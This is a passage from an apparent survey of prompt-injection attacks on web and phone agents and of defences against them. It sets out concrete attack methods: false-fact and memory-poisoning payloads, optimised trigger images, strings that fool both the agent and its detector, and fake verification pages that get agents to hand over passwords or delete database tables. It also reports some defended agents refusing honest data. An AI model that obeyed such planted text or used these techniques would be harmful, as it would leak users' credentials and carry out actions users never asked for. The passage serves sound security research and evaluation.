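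Success meant only that the agent pressed "Accept", so these figures don't measure how often harm would follow. The attacker already controls the app and may be able to collect whatever the user enters there, so the additional danger is that the agent may go on to do something harmful in a different app.

### False facts without a command

A payload can be false information with no instruction in it. Suppose a user asks an agent to return a pair of shoes, and a comment on the shop's page gives a false address for returns. The agent can follow the user's request and still send the shoes to the attacker. The false account numbers in the previous section work in much the same way.

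A detector that looks for commands would miss such a comment, which contains none. To recognise the attack, the detector would need the real address, which may not be on the page. *WAInjectBench*, a benchmark of detectors for web agents, reports that current detectors perform well against explicit attacks but poorly against subtle ones.

Slanted wording can also influence an agent without stating anything clearly false. Franklin and colleagues cite several experiments on this weakness. In one, the word "more" or "less" in logically equivalent maths problems pushed language models' answers in the direction of the word. Models also use information less reliably when it is in the middle of a long text than at the beginning or end. These experiments show that presentation affects a model's conclusions, but they don't measure how often an attacker could use this effect to cause a harmful action.

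Attacks on phones provide some evidence. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the automated attacker could choose among five strategies, one of which was to supply false premises instead of direct instructions. However, the overall success rates combine all five strategies, so they don't show how well false premises work alone.

### Payloads stored in memory and files

Some agents keep notes between sessions so that users don't have to repeat their preferences. The notes may be in a text file or a searchable database. An attack through this memory takes at least two sessions.

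1. The agent reads the attacker's content during an ordinary task.
2. It saves part of that content, perhaps as a fact about the user or a tip for using a website.
3. In a later session, a new request matches the saved note, and the memory system adds the note to the model's context.
4. The agent acts on the note.

By the last step, the agent may have no record that the note came from a stranger's web page, and the note may look like something the user said. Someone who investigates the harmful action by reading only that session's log won't find the original source.

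Screening content when it first arrives may not help. Franklin and colleagues describe "latent memory poisoning", in which stored data looks harmless and has a malicious effect only when the agent retrieves it in a particular context. An attacker can also skip the first session by adding false statements to a document collection that the agent searches.

The attacker needs the agent to save the content and then retrieve it for the right request. Chang and colleagues' work on document search, described earlier, suggests that retrieval can be a serious obstacle unless the attacker tailors the text to the search system. But a saved payload could work in any later session until someone deletes it.

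There is less evidence on attacks through memory than on attacks through web pages. Franklin and colleagues cite experiments that corrupted the memory of retrieval systems. IterInject never fully succeeded in making lasting changes in Claude Code, but it tested only three goals of this kind.

Memory also matters within a single session. One agent design in the WASP benchmark kept no record of earlier steps, so it would lose an injected instruction as soon as it left the page. Evtimov and colleagues avoided this by putting the instruction in the web address of the next page, which the agent received along with the page.

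An attacker can also use an agent once to make a change that keeps working without the agent. One attacker goal in WASP is to add a command to a start-up file in the user's code repository. Another is to set up a webhook, which would automatically notify the attacker's server of new comments on the project.

### What an ordinary user can write

Most outsiders can't edit a page's code. Evtimov and colleagues designed WASP around attackers who can write comments, forum posts or GitLab issues (problem reports). These attackers can't change the layout, create pop-ups or edit other people's text.

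The benchmark has 21 attacker goals, including deleting a project and changing the email address on a user's account. The researchers combined each goal with two easy user tasks, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue, and with two forms of injection, for 84 tests per agent. They used GPT-4o to judge from the agent's reasoning and actions whether the attack had diverted the agent. A program then checked whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal.

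| Agent's model | What the agent receives | Diverted | Attacker's goal completed | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Accessibility tree | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o | Accessibility tree and labelled screenshot | 42.9% | 3.6% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained to rank instructions by source | Accessibility tree | 53.6% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| o1, trained to rank instructions by source | Accessibility tree | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
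| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Screenshot | 58.3% | 6.0% | 56.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Screenshot | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |

The attacks often diverted the agents but seldom achieved the attackers' goals. The rates for these two outcomes are easy to confuse. *When Bots Take the Bait*, for example, gives WASP's attack success rates as 16% to 86%, which is the range for how often agents were diverted.

To see why the attacks stalled, the researchers labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand for one user task. In nearly half the cases, its first action after reading the injection helped the attacker. It then sometimes returned to the user's task, and often clicked on irrelevant things while its written reasoning was about the attacker's goal. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence" and conclude that the agent's limited ability holds these attacks back more than the strength of the injection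 does.

The agents were weak. On a standard set of ordinary tasks for the same two sites, GPT-4o completed at most 19% and o1 completed 21%. WASP's low completion rates therefore provide little evidence about how current agents would fare.

### Pages that change

An attacker who can upload a picture doesn't control where it will appear. A shopping site may show it in a different position to each visitor, surrounded by different products and advertisements. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects trigger images, which are pictures with small pixel changes that steer an agent working from screenshots.

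Attacks that use trigger images closely resemble classifier evasion. The attacker adds a change δ to an ordinary picture, such as a product photo, altering each pixel value by at most ε, which was 32 out of 255 in this study. The attacker wants the agent to take an action, in this case opening a web address the attacker chose, instead of producing a label.

Earlier methods optimised the image by itself or with a few similar backgrounds. The new method, Chameleon, generates many realistic copies of the target site, with the image in different positions and surroundings, and looks for a change that works across them. It minimises

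L = L_CE(a, â) + λ · (A_out / A_in), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

L_CE is small when the agent's output a is likely to match the attacker's chosen action â. A_in is the average attention the model gives to the trigger image, and A_out is the average for the rest of the screen. The second term therefore favours changes that draw the model's attention to the image, and λ sets the weight of that term.

Zhang and colleagues tested the images on simulated versions of six shopping, social media and music sites, with 1,200 test cases per site. The table gives average success rates.

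| Agent's model | Image optimised alone | Image optimised on 12 hand-made screenshots | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 3.9% | 5.8% | 26.2% |
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | 5.3% | 6.8% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.6% | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6.4% | 11.1% | 50.1% |

Most trigger images optimised for a fixed page thus fail when the page changes, but an attacker who prepares for the changes can recover much of the lost effectiveness. The variety of training pages mattered more than the attention term. With OS-Atlas, replacing the simulated pages with 100 manually collected screenshots reduced Chameleon's success rate from 32.6% to 16.7%, and removing the attention term reduced it to 28.0%.

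The comparison favours Chameleon because the test pages came from the same simulator as its training pages, with different images and instructions. However, the scoring was strict, counting only exact matches with the attacker's chosen action.

A more important limitation is that the attacker needs access to the model's internals. Images optimised on one model sometimes worked on closely related models. On one site, images optimised on Qwen2-VL succeeded 14% of the time against OS-Atlas, which is derived from it, and images optimised on OS-Atlas succeeded 19% of the time against Qwen2-VL. No image transferred to or from LLaVA, the only unrelated model. Text optimised with GCG showed a similar pattern. Trigger images have therefore been shown to threaten mainly agents built on openly available models, and the study tested only small models.

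The pixel changes are also fragile. On one site, adding random noise of up to 8 on the same scale reduced the success rate against LLaVA from 60.8% to 11.8%, although it visibly degraded the pictures. Telling the agent to ignore injected instructions reduced the rate only to 60.2%, as expected, because the attack doesn't depend on written instructions.

### Whether the agent will reach the payload

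A payload has no effect if the agent never reads it. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that chooses injection points by tracking where an agent goes.

1. The agent performs an ordinary task, and the system records the pages and elements it reads.
2. A language model ranks those elements by how visible they are to the agent, how easily an outsider could write there and how much text would fit.
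3. The system puts a placeholder in the best location and runs the agent again to see where the text appears in the model's context.
4. It writes a payload for that context, tries it on the model alone and revises it.
5. It runs the whole agent with the payload in place. If the agent read the payload but ignored it, the system rewrites the text. If the payload never appeared or arrived incomplete, the system tries the next location.

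This search requires a copy of the agent whose traffic the attacker can observe. The finished attack needs only an ordinary user account.

Syros and colleagues tested agents in a sandbox with a code-hosting site, a forum, a marketplace and a database tool. Their reported results add up to 100 runs. The agent adopted the attacker's goal in 71 of these and completed it in 44, which are the paper's "44 new attacks". None of the agents had a dedicated defence against injection.

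Replies and comments were the best injection points on all three sites where the researchers planted payloads. Anyone can add them, and the agent reads them as part of its task. New forum posts mostly failed because other posts buried them before the agent arrived.

The most successful attack against GPT-4o on the forum stole the user's password in four of five runs. The model hesitated when a payload directly asked for login details, but readily entered them on a fake page presented as a verification step for the user's task. In two of five runs of another test, a reply on the marketplace led the agent to log in to a separate database with stored credentials and delete a table.

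These results complicate WASP's explanation for incomplete attacks. GPT-4o completed the attacker's goal in 25 of the 52 MUZZLE runs in which it had adopted that goal. That is a much higher share than in WASP, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the sites and the software around the model differed. In a direct comparison on three sites, with ten runs on each, WASP's fixed wording succeeded 20% of the time and MUZZLE's payloads 86.7%. The test used goals that MUZZLE had already achieved, which exaggerates the gap. Still, WASP's attacks probably stalled because of weak payloads as well as weak agents.

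The agent's design also affected whether it recovered. BrowserUse, an agent that plans and acts in one loop, sometimes detected the diversion and returned to the user's task. Agent-E has a planner that hands each step to a separate browsing component and receives only whether the step succeeded, so it didn't receive any information about what that component was doing once an attacker had hijacked it. On the code-hosting site, Agent-E completed the attacker's goal in 7 of 15 runs and BrowserUse in 3 of 15.

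Jin and colleagues measured how often phone agents miss a payload altogether. They compared three ways of choosing where to place it, using 83 test cases across 12 apps.

| How the location was chosen | Missed by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Missed by Gemini with UI-Ins-7B | Missed by GUI-Owl-1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a security expert, once per task | 13.3% | 12.0% | 22.9% |
| From the route of an agent with a different base model | 12.0% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
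| From the agent's own route | 4.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |

A benchmark that places attacks at fixed locations would record a safe result every time the agent failed to reach the attack. This error would favor GUI-Owl most because it often strays from the expected route. Even when the location is chosen from the agent's own route, the agent can still miss the attack by taking a different path on the next run.

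In 44 of the 83 cases, the payload was text in an email, a message or other user-written content. Payloads that the system revised after each failure succeeded 78.0% to 81.8% of the time, depending on the agent. Fixed wordings from an earlier benchmark succeeded 10.6% of the time against both Gemini agents and 40.9% against GUI-Owl. The revised attacks were often hard for a user to notice. When they succeeded in stealing or altering data, the Gemini 3.1 Pro agent still finished the user's task 68.1% of the time, counting only tasks it could normally complete.

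Two scoring choices may inflate the success rates for text. The scoring combined automatic checks with a language model's judgement, so that an attack could count as successful even if the agent tried to follow the payload but made mistakes. Some attacks aimed only to stop the user's task, and these counted as successful if the task failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed about 45% of the tasks without any attack, so some of these tasks may have failed anyway.

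The attacker in these tests also knew the user's task and could watch an agent perform it beforehand. When the locations came from another agent's route, the payload still reached the target agent in at least 84% of cases, which suggests that an attacker loses fairly little by not knowing which agent will come. The comparison doesn't measure how much an attacker would lose by not knowing the task.

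## Do defences that filter text or train the model hold?

An attacker who can study a defence that filters text or trains the model, and then retry, usually gets past it, though most of these defences stop some fixed, widely known payloads. Some models trained in 2026 against an adapting attacker have held up much better, but mainly against attackers like the ones used in training. These defences either change or screen the text the model receives, or train the model to treat some of that text differently. Checks on the agent's proposed actions are a separate kind of defence.

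### How the defences work

Prompt-level defences change the model's input but not the model itself. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, for example with special delimiters around each tool output, so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the tool output, just before the model's next decision. Both are easy to add, but they depend on the model following the developer's text over the attacker's, which the attacker is trying to prevent.

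Training-based defences try to teach the model to prefer trusted instructions to injected ones. The instruction hierarchy proposed by Wallace and colleagues ranks text in the model's context by source, with the system prompt first, followed by the developer's message, the user's message and tool outputs. Training teaches the model to follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict. StruQ trains a model on prompts in which reserved markers separate the instruction from the data, and teaches it to ignore instructions in the data. SecAlign trains a model on pairs of answers, one that obeys the user and one that obeys the injected instruction, and makes the first more probable relative to the second. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained this way.

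A detector scores each tool output before the agent reads it. If the score reaches a threshold, which the operator can set, the detector raises an alarm and the software drops the text or stops the task. PIGuard, Protect AI's detector and Meta's PromptGuard are small language models fine-tuned on harmless text and known attacks. Google's Model Armor is proprietary.

Two other defences rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel uses the kind of secret-phrase test described earlier, with a separate model that has to repeat the phrase. MELON compares two runs of the agent, and the second replaces the user's request q with a neutral request q₀ to summarise the tool outputs. If C(q, o) is the set of tool calls that the agent makes given request q and tool outputs o, MELON raises an alarm when

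C(q, o) ∩ C(q₀, o) ≠ ∅.

That is, at least one tool call must appear in both runs.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues released their study of 12 defences in October 2025, and it later appeared at USENIX Security 2026. Ten of the 12 are the prompt-injection defences just described. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, protect against jailbreaks.

For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to succeed. They used gradients only against RPO. Their reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that made five attempts per session, ran 32 sessions per test case and learned from the scores. It also received the methodology section of the paper that introduced the defence. The search attack worked much like TAP, with up to 800 queries per case. The fourth method was a public contest for human attackers.

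The table shows the search results on 80 AgentDojo cases for two of the four models. The static attack, one of AgentDojo's fixed templates, never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence.

| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Utility without an attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
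| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Nasr and colleagues report that static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompt-level defences. The 1% rate was for Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, where static attacks succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting. The search succeeded in 95% to 100% of cases against both defences on every model except GPT-5 Mini.

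Meta SecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, and the search raised that rate to 96%. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker had to make the model print a chosen phrase. It succeeded in every case, mostly with text that imitated a system prompt. It also succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers.

The secret-knowledge defences failed because an attacker can pass the test and still redirect the agent. In the evaluation of Data Sentinel, the user asked for one text-classification task and the attacker had to make the model do another. The reinforcement-learning attacker got past the detector every time, and the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence. When the researchers gave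 it full details of the defence, the search soon found payloads that took effect only in the run with the user's real request, and its success rate rose to 95%.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompt-level defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. Their results for GPT-5 Mini are less clear, since Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. They expect a larger budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini too, but didn't test this. They ran only one search per case, and such searches vary a lot from run to run, so the size of Spotlighting's benefit is uncertain.

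PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Some of its apparent strength may therefore come from blocking a lot of text, whether harmful or not.

### What human attackers found

The contest offered $20,000 in prizes and drew more than 500 participants, who wrote payloads for AgentDojo tasks. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but the organisers didn't tell them which defence, if any, was in place. Participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

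The researchers compared people with the search attack on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred tried each combination and the search had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two scored lower than the search. A skilled person was thus roughly as good as the search.

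The success rate per submission was sometimes higher with a defence than without one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 43.7% with Spotlighting, against 28.8% without it, and 23.8% with PromptGuard, against 9.3% without it. This is weak evidence that the defences helped attackers, because participants could have reused a payload that had worked on the other version of the same task. MELON, however, cut the rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode from 11.1% to 0.4%.

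### Breaking the agent and its detector together

In an earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) used gradients to break eight defences. Three were detectors, four changed the prompt or reworded the tool output, and one fine-tuned the model on failed attacks. The researchers assumed an attacker with full access to the agent's model and the defence.

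Against a detector, the attacker has to find a string s that makes the agent act and also makes the detector label the text as safe. In outline, the attacker maximises

log P_agent(y | x ⊕ s) + log P_detector(safe | x ⊕ s),

where x is the text containing the injection, x ⊕ s is that text with the string added, and y is the start of the agent's harmful action. If the two models split text into tokens differently, the attacker improves one term at a time and alternates between them.

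Before this optimisation, a fine-tuned detector caught 61% of the attacks on each of two agents. Afterwards it caught 1% on one and 10% on the other. A language model asked to judge the text caught 34% and 72% before the optimisation, and none afterwards. A third detector, which looked for improbable strings of words, caught 65% of ordinary gradient-optimised text, but only 1% after the researchers switched to a method that produces more natural wording.

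Every adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time. Fine-tuning had reduced the success rate of the original attacks on an agent based on Vicuna-7B from 56% to 12%, but like the other defences, it failed against adaptive attacks.

These results are weak evidence about current agents. Both models were small and are now old, the test had only 100 cases, and few attackers have access to the weights of a commercial agent. An attack counted as a success once the model produced a call to the right tool, which is easier than completing a whole task. The study is better evidence that an attacker can use a single search to find text that both evades a detector and triggers the tool call.

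### Why a stricter detector blocks honest work

Many of the payloads that got past the detectors in Nasr and colleagues' study looked like ordinary business text, such as a company procedure, as did the payloads that worked against GPT-5. A detector given only the text often can't determine whether the procedure exists or whether the user would want the agent to follow it.

Some users also ask the agent to act on whatever a document says. *AutoDojo* divides user requests into those that specify the whole action, those that name the action but leave details such as an amount to the document, and those that leave the action itself open. Attacks succeeded far more often against the last kind. If a user asks an agent to deal with the tasks in an email, a planted task looks much like the other tasks there.

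Stricter screening therefore produces more false alarms, and these matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose that one page in 10,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches 90% of malicious pages and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. These numbers are invented, but a detector with such rates would look good in most tests. The share of alarms that are genuine is

(0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0089, or 0.89%.

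In a million pages, there would be 90 genuine alarms and 9,999 false ones. For half the alarms to be genuine, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless page in 11,000. A person who had to review every alarm would soon learn to dismiss them. Software that drops flagged pages automatically removes the need for review, but the agent loses legitimate information. If errors are independent, a 1% false alarm rate would affect about 14% of attack-free tasks with 15 tool outputs each.

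Detectors vary widely in how often they raise false alarms. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 of them on the tool outputs an agent would receive. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's tasks with no attack present, so every flag was a false alarm. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the outputs, which would have interrupted 59.8% of the tasks. One flagged output was a short confirmation that a password had been updated. The second version of Protect AI's detector would have interrupted 69.1% of the tasks.

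Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. When Liu set the PIGuard detector's threshold to give 1% false alarms, it caught only 2.1% of AgentDojo's injected outputs. On BIPIA, an older benchmark, it caught 95.1% at the same false alarm rate. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which probably explains the difference. The data also included most of InjecAgent's attack instructions, but only as short prompts. When Liu inserted those instructions into tool outputs, PIGuard caught them no more often than instructions that weren't in its training data. The form of the training examples evidently matters more than whether they contain the attacker's words.

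*PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports a similar trade-off between catching attacks and passing harmless text, which no threshold removed on any of the three detectors it tested. The detectors scored some harmless passages that used security vocabulary as almost certain injections. Moving the threshold helps little with such passages because they get the same scores as attacks.

Some newer detectors do much better. One from Horizon-Labs, trained on agent-style inputs, flagged none of the 339 honest AgentDojo outputs in Liu's tests. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 82.2% of AgentDojo's injected outputs and all of those in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. But with only 339 honest outputs tested, its true false alarm rate on AgentDojo could still be nearly 1%, far above the one in 11,000 in the example. It also wrongly flagged 0.7% of τ-bench's honest outputs.

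Liu tested only fixed attacks and treats the detection rates as upper bounds. Results for Meta's Prompt Guard 2 show that detectors could do much worse against attackers who search for an attack that works. Its larger version caught 69.4% of AgentDojo's injected outputs in Liu's tests, with few false alarms. But Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in 94% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro behind Meta's detector.

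A filter can also select text by its relevance to the user's request, without trying to recognise attacks. In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) describe such a filter, which needs no training, and report that it was the only defence they tested that stayed usable against a fully adaptive attacker. Relevance is a sensible test for payloads that ask for something unrelated, such as emailing a stranger during a hotel search. It seems less suited to a false account number in a bill, because the number is relevant to paying the bill.

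### What an imperfect defence is worth

Defenders can reply that real attackers have fewer advantages than the attackers in these studies. Nasr and colleagues gave the search attack each detector's confidence score, let it fail hundreds of times without penalty and set no realistic limit on computing resources. They say they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it would be to break. They also accept that detectors are easy to install and can stop unsophisticated attackers.

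Their data show roughly how many more queries an attacker needs when a defence is in place. Against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search needed 13 queries. Spotlighting raised this to 14, Protect AI's detector to 30 and PIGuard to 46. The medians leave out searches that never succeeded, so they understate the benefit, particularly for PIGuard. Even so, a few dozen automated queries take little effort. The extra queries would matter more to an attacker who had to send each attempt to a real company, where one alarm might lead staff to block the sender.

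*AutoDojo* tests a much less privileged attacker, who doesn't know which defence is in place or what the user asked for. The attacker learns only how often each payload succeeded and has a small budget for rewriting it with a language model. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks, but this attacker succeeded against it 28.0% of the time. Five defences had kept the fixed attacks' success rate near zero on that model, and this attacker did better against all of them except Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls.

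The 28.0% attack success rate is well below the 71% in Nasr and colleagues' study. The models and tasks differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much an attacker's resources matter, but it is consistent with the defenders' reply. PIGuard can reduce the number of successful attacks even if a determined attacker will get through, but a 28% success rate would still be far too high for an agent that can transfer money.

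### Training against an attacker that adapts

Nasr and colleagues compare Meta SecAlign and similar defences with early work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of altered images also failed against new attacks. Image classifiers became meaningfully more robust only when researchers kept generating new attacks against the model as it trained. Several groups applied this idea to agents in 2026.

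Training a model against an adaptive attacker doesn't help much if the attacker keeps producing the same kind of attack. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on payloads from an attacker rewarded only for success. The attacker settled on two templates. After this training, the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

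Their own method, RETA, also rewards the attacker for variety. A program maintains a dictionary of known attack strategies and scores how well it explains each new payload, from 0 to 1. The attacker's extra reward is

r = 1 − (explanation score),

so a reworded version of a familiar trick earns little. The defending model then trains on the successful payloads. It earns rewards for avoiding the attacker's task, completing the user's task, and reasoning about whether its next tool call follows from the user's request.

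He and colleagues tested RETA and seven older defences with six adaptive attacks. These are average results for Qwen3-4B.

| Defence | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks | Utility without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% | 57.7% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
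| Data Sentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% | 57.7% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 54.6% |
| Meta SecAlign's method | 3.5% | 12.5% | 64.9% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% | 60.8% |

The static and adaptive columns come from different sets of cases, so a small difference between them means little. But the difference for PIGuard is large, since it stopped nearly all the static attacks and gave no protection against the adaptive ones.

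The most successful attack on RETA worked in 3 of 40 cases (7.5%), but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be as high as 20%. In some of the failures, the model correctly described the injected request as untrustworthy but still carried it out. In others, it refused to use honest data that the user's task required.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, train the attacker and defender together. The attacker can plant several payloads during one task and revise later ones according to how the agent responded. The defender's reward at the end of a run is

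- 1 if it completed the user's task and the attack failed,
- −0.2 if the attack failed but the user's task remained unfinished,
- −1 if the attack succeeded.

An agent that refuses everything would lose points. The attacker and defender each train against earlier versions of the other, so the defender continues to face old attacks. The defender then trains on examples in which stronger models completed tasks safely under attack.

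Training an attacker and a defender together, and also training the defender on examples from stronger models, reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on Qwen3.5-9B from 41.3% to 0.2%. The share of attacked tasks that the agent completed safely rose from 39.6% to 76.2%, and utility without an attack did not fall. Joint training alone was not enough, since attacks still succeeded 25.8% of the time before the defender learned from the stronger models' examples. With eight attempts per case, using four saved attackers, the final attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 5.0%.

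The 0.2% figure depends heavily on the attacker, which had the same base model as the defender. This attacker succeeded only 0.8% of the time against GPT-5.4, which had received none of this training, so it may be too weak to expose a strong model's flaws. On a separate benchmark, AgentLAB, where GPT-5.4 wrote the adaptive attacks, training reduced their success rate from 37.4% to 14.1%. The AgentLAB result is probably a better guide to how the model would fare against an unfamiliar attacker.

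A defence that works in one part of an agent's input can also fail in another. In *TRACER*, Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026) found that the same attack succeeded 18% of the time as a follow-up message and 53% of the time in retrieved text. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on attacks presented in different ways reduced the success rate in retrieved text from 65.5% to 6.1%. Their test used school mathematics problems, so it doesn't show how the model would perform as an agent with access to email or money.

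OpenAI made the largest effort of this kind when it trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, an attacker model. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing time as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. Like He and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker facing a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so they trained GPT-Red against many different models.

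To test whether GPT-5.6 had learned more than a list of attacks, researchers trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's payloads and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on whole datasets and agentic coding tasks that they had held back from training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. Some of the recorded failures were scoring errors or ambiguous cases. It resisted every attack in a test that used payloads people had written for an earlier contest. In a test of direct injection with payloads that imitated the model's own reasoning, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

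Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as "far from solved". Yin and colleagues' independent attacker broke versions of GPT-5.6 much more often than GPT-Red did, although the tests differed.

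## What do checks on the agent's actions add?

An action check examines a proposed tool call or click before the software carries it out, so it can stop an attack even after the model has started following the attacker's instruction. Some of these checks have resisted adaptive attackers better than text filters have. They work best when the attacker's goal is unrelated to the user's request, and much worse when the harmful action resembles a step in the task. Stricter checks block useful actions as well as harmful ones.

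Text filters struggle with payloads that ask for something ordinary, such as a hotel reservation. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking whether an action serves the intended tasks instead of whether it is harmful. A hotel reservation would fail this check if the user had asked for a summary of the day's email.

### Judging each call against the task

Task Shield uses a language model to extract the instructions from every message in the conversation, including the agent's plans, its tool calls and any directions in a tool output. The model then scores how much each instruction e contributes to each of the user's goals t, from 0 to 1. Task Shield adds up the scores,

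total(e) = Σₜ score(e, t),

and treats the instruction as misaligned if the total is 0. It blocks misaligned tool calls and sends the agent a warning with a reminder of the user's goals, so that the agent can try again.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Task Shield reduced the success rate of the strongest of three fixed attacks from 47.7% to 2.1%. Under attack, the agent completed 69.8% of users' tasks, up from 50.1%. Nine of the 13 attacks that still succeeded were in the Banking suite, perhaps because users and attackers there often want the same kind of action, a payment.

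A call passes if the model finds that it contributes at all to the user's goals. Jia and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to complete a to-do list. If an attacker added an item to the list, a call to carry out that item would also pass.

DeAction applies the same idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) designed it to find actions that depart from the user's task and help the agent correct them. It receives the current screenshot, the task, a summary of earlier steps and the proposed action, but not the address behind a button, so it has to judge a click from the button's appearance.

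### Testing whether outside content caused the call

Some checks test where a call came from instead of judging whether it looks sensible. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, start from the idea that in honest work the user's request is the main cause of a tool call, and outside content mostly supplies facts and details. In an attack, the outside content has to push the agent towards the call. They call the strength of this push on a call c its control effect:

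CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c).

Here p(c) is the probability that the agent proposes c after reading the real tool outputs, and p₀(c) is the probability that it proposes c after reading versions that contain the same facts but no longer steer the agent. These probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models, so AttriGuard approximates the comparison by rerunning the agent's latest step.

1. The agent proposes a tool call in the normal way.
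2. A language model rewrites the tool outputs to weaken their influence. It turns structured data into plain sentences and commands into third-person reports. A stricter setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary.
3. The same agent receives the user's request, the real record of its earlier actions and the rewritten outputs, and proposes its next call again. The software doesn't carry out this second proposal.
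4. If the same call appears in both versions, AttriGuard allows it. If the tool matches but the details differ, another language model decides whether the original call is consistent with the user's task. If the tool doesn't appear in the second proposal, AttriGuard blocks the call.

The rewriting has to be fairly aggressive. With only the first kind of rewriting, attacks on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 12.2% of the time, and adding the second kind reduced this to zero. Giving the agent only the rewritten outputs avoids the extra run, but the agent completed fewer tasks this way because the rewriting also damages useful details.

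No fixed attack succeeded against AttriGuard in the AgentDojo tests. He, Zhu and colleagues then gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. It succeeded in 4 cases (7%) with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6 (10%) with Llama 3.3 70B. On Gemini, the same kind of attacker succeeded in 82% of cases against MELON and 52% against PIGuard. Raising the limit to 500 attempts produced no further successes against AttriGuard on Gemini.

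All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The attacker only had to suggest that the site had more information, and the agent treated the visit as a reasonable part of its research. The call survived the rewriting because the text had no command to weaken. Because there were so few cases and only one vulnerable goal, the low success rates depend heavily on which goals the benchmark includes. An attacker whose goals fit the user's task more often could do much better.

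AttriGuard also can't check whether information is true. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the bill contains a false account number, the rewritten bill contains that number too, so the agent would make the same payment with either version. He, Zhu and colleagues exclude cases in which the user lets untrusted content fully determine the action or a critical detail. They removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases, either for this reason or because the attack required no tool call.

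### Removing the suspect content and continuing

AgentSentry, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), also repeats the agent's latest step, but tries to save the task after finding an attack. Each time a tool returns content, it compares what the agent would do in up to four situations. The agent has either the user's real request or a test prompt asking whether the content is trying to direct it, and either the original content or a copy without the suspect passages. For a proposed action a, the most direct comparison keeps the user's request in place:

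S(a) = p(a | original content) − p(a | cleaned content).

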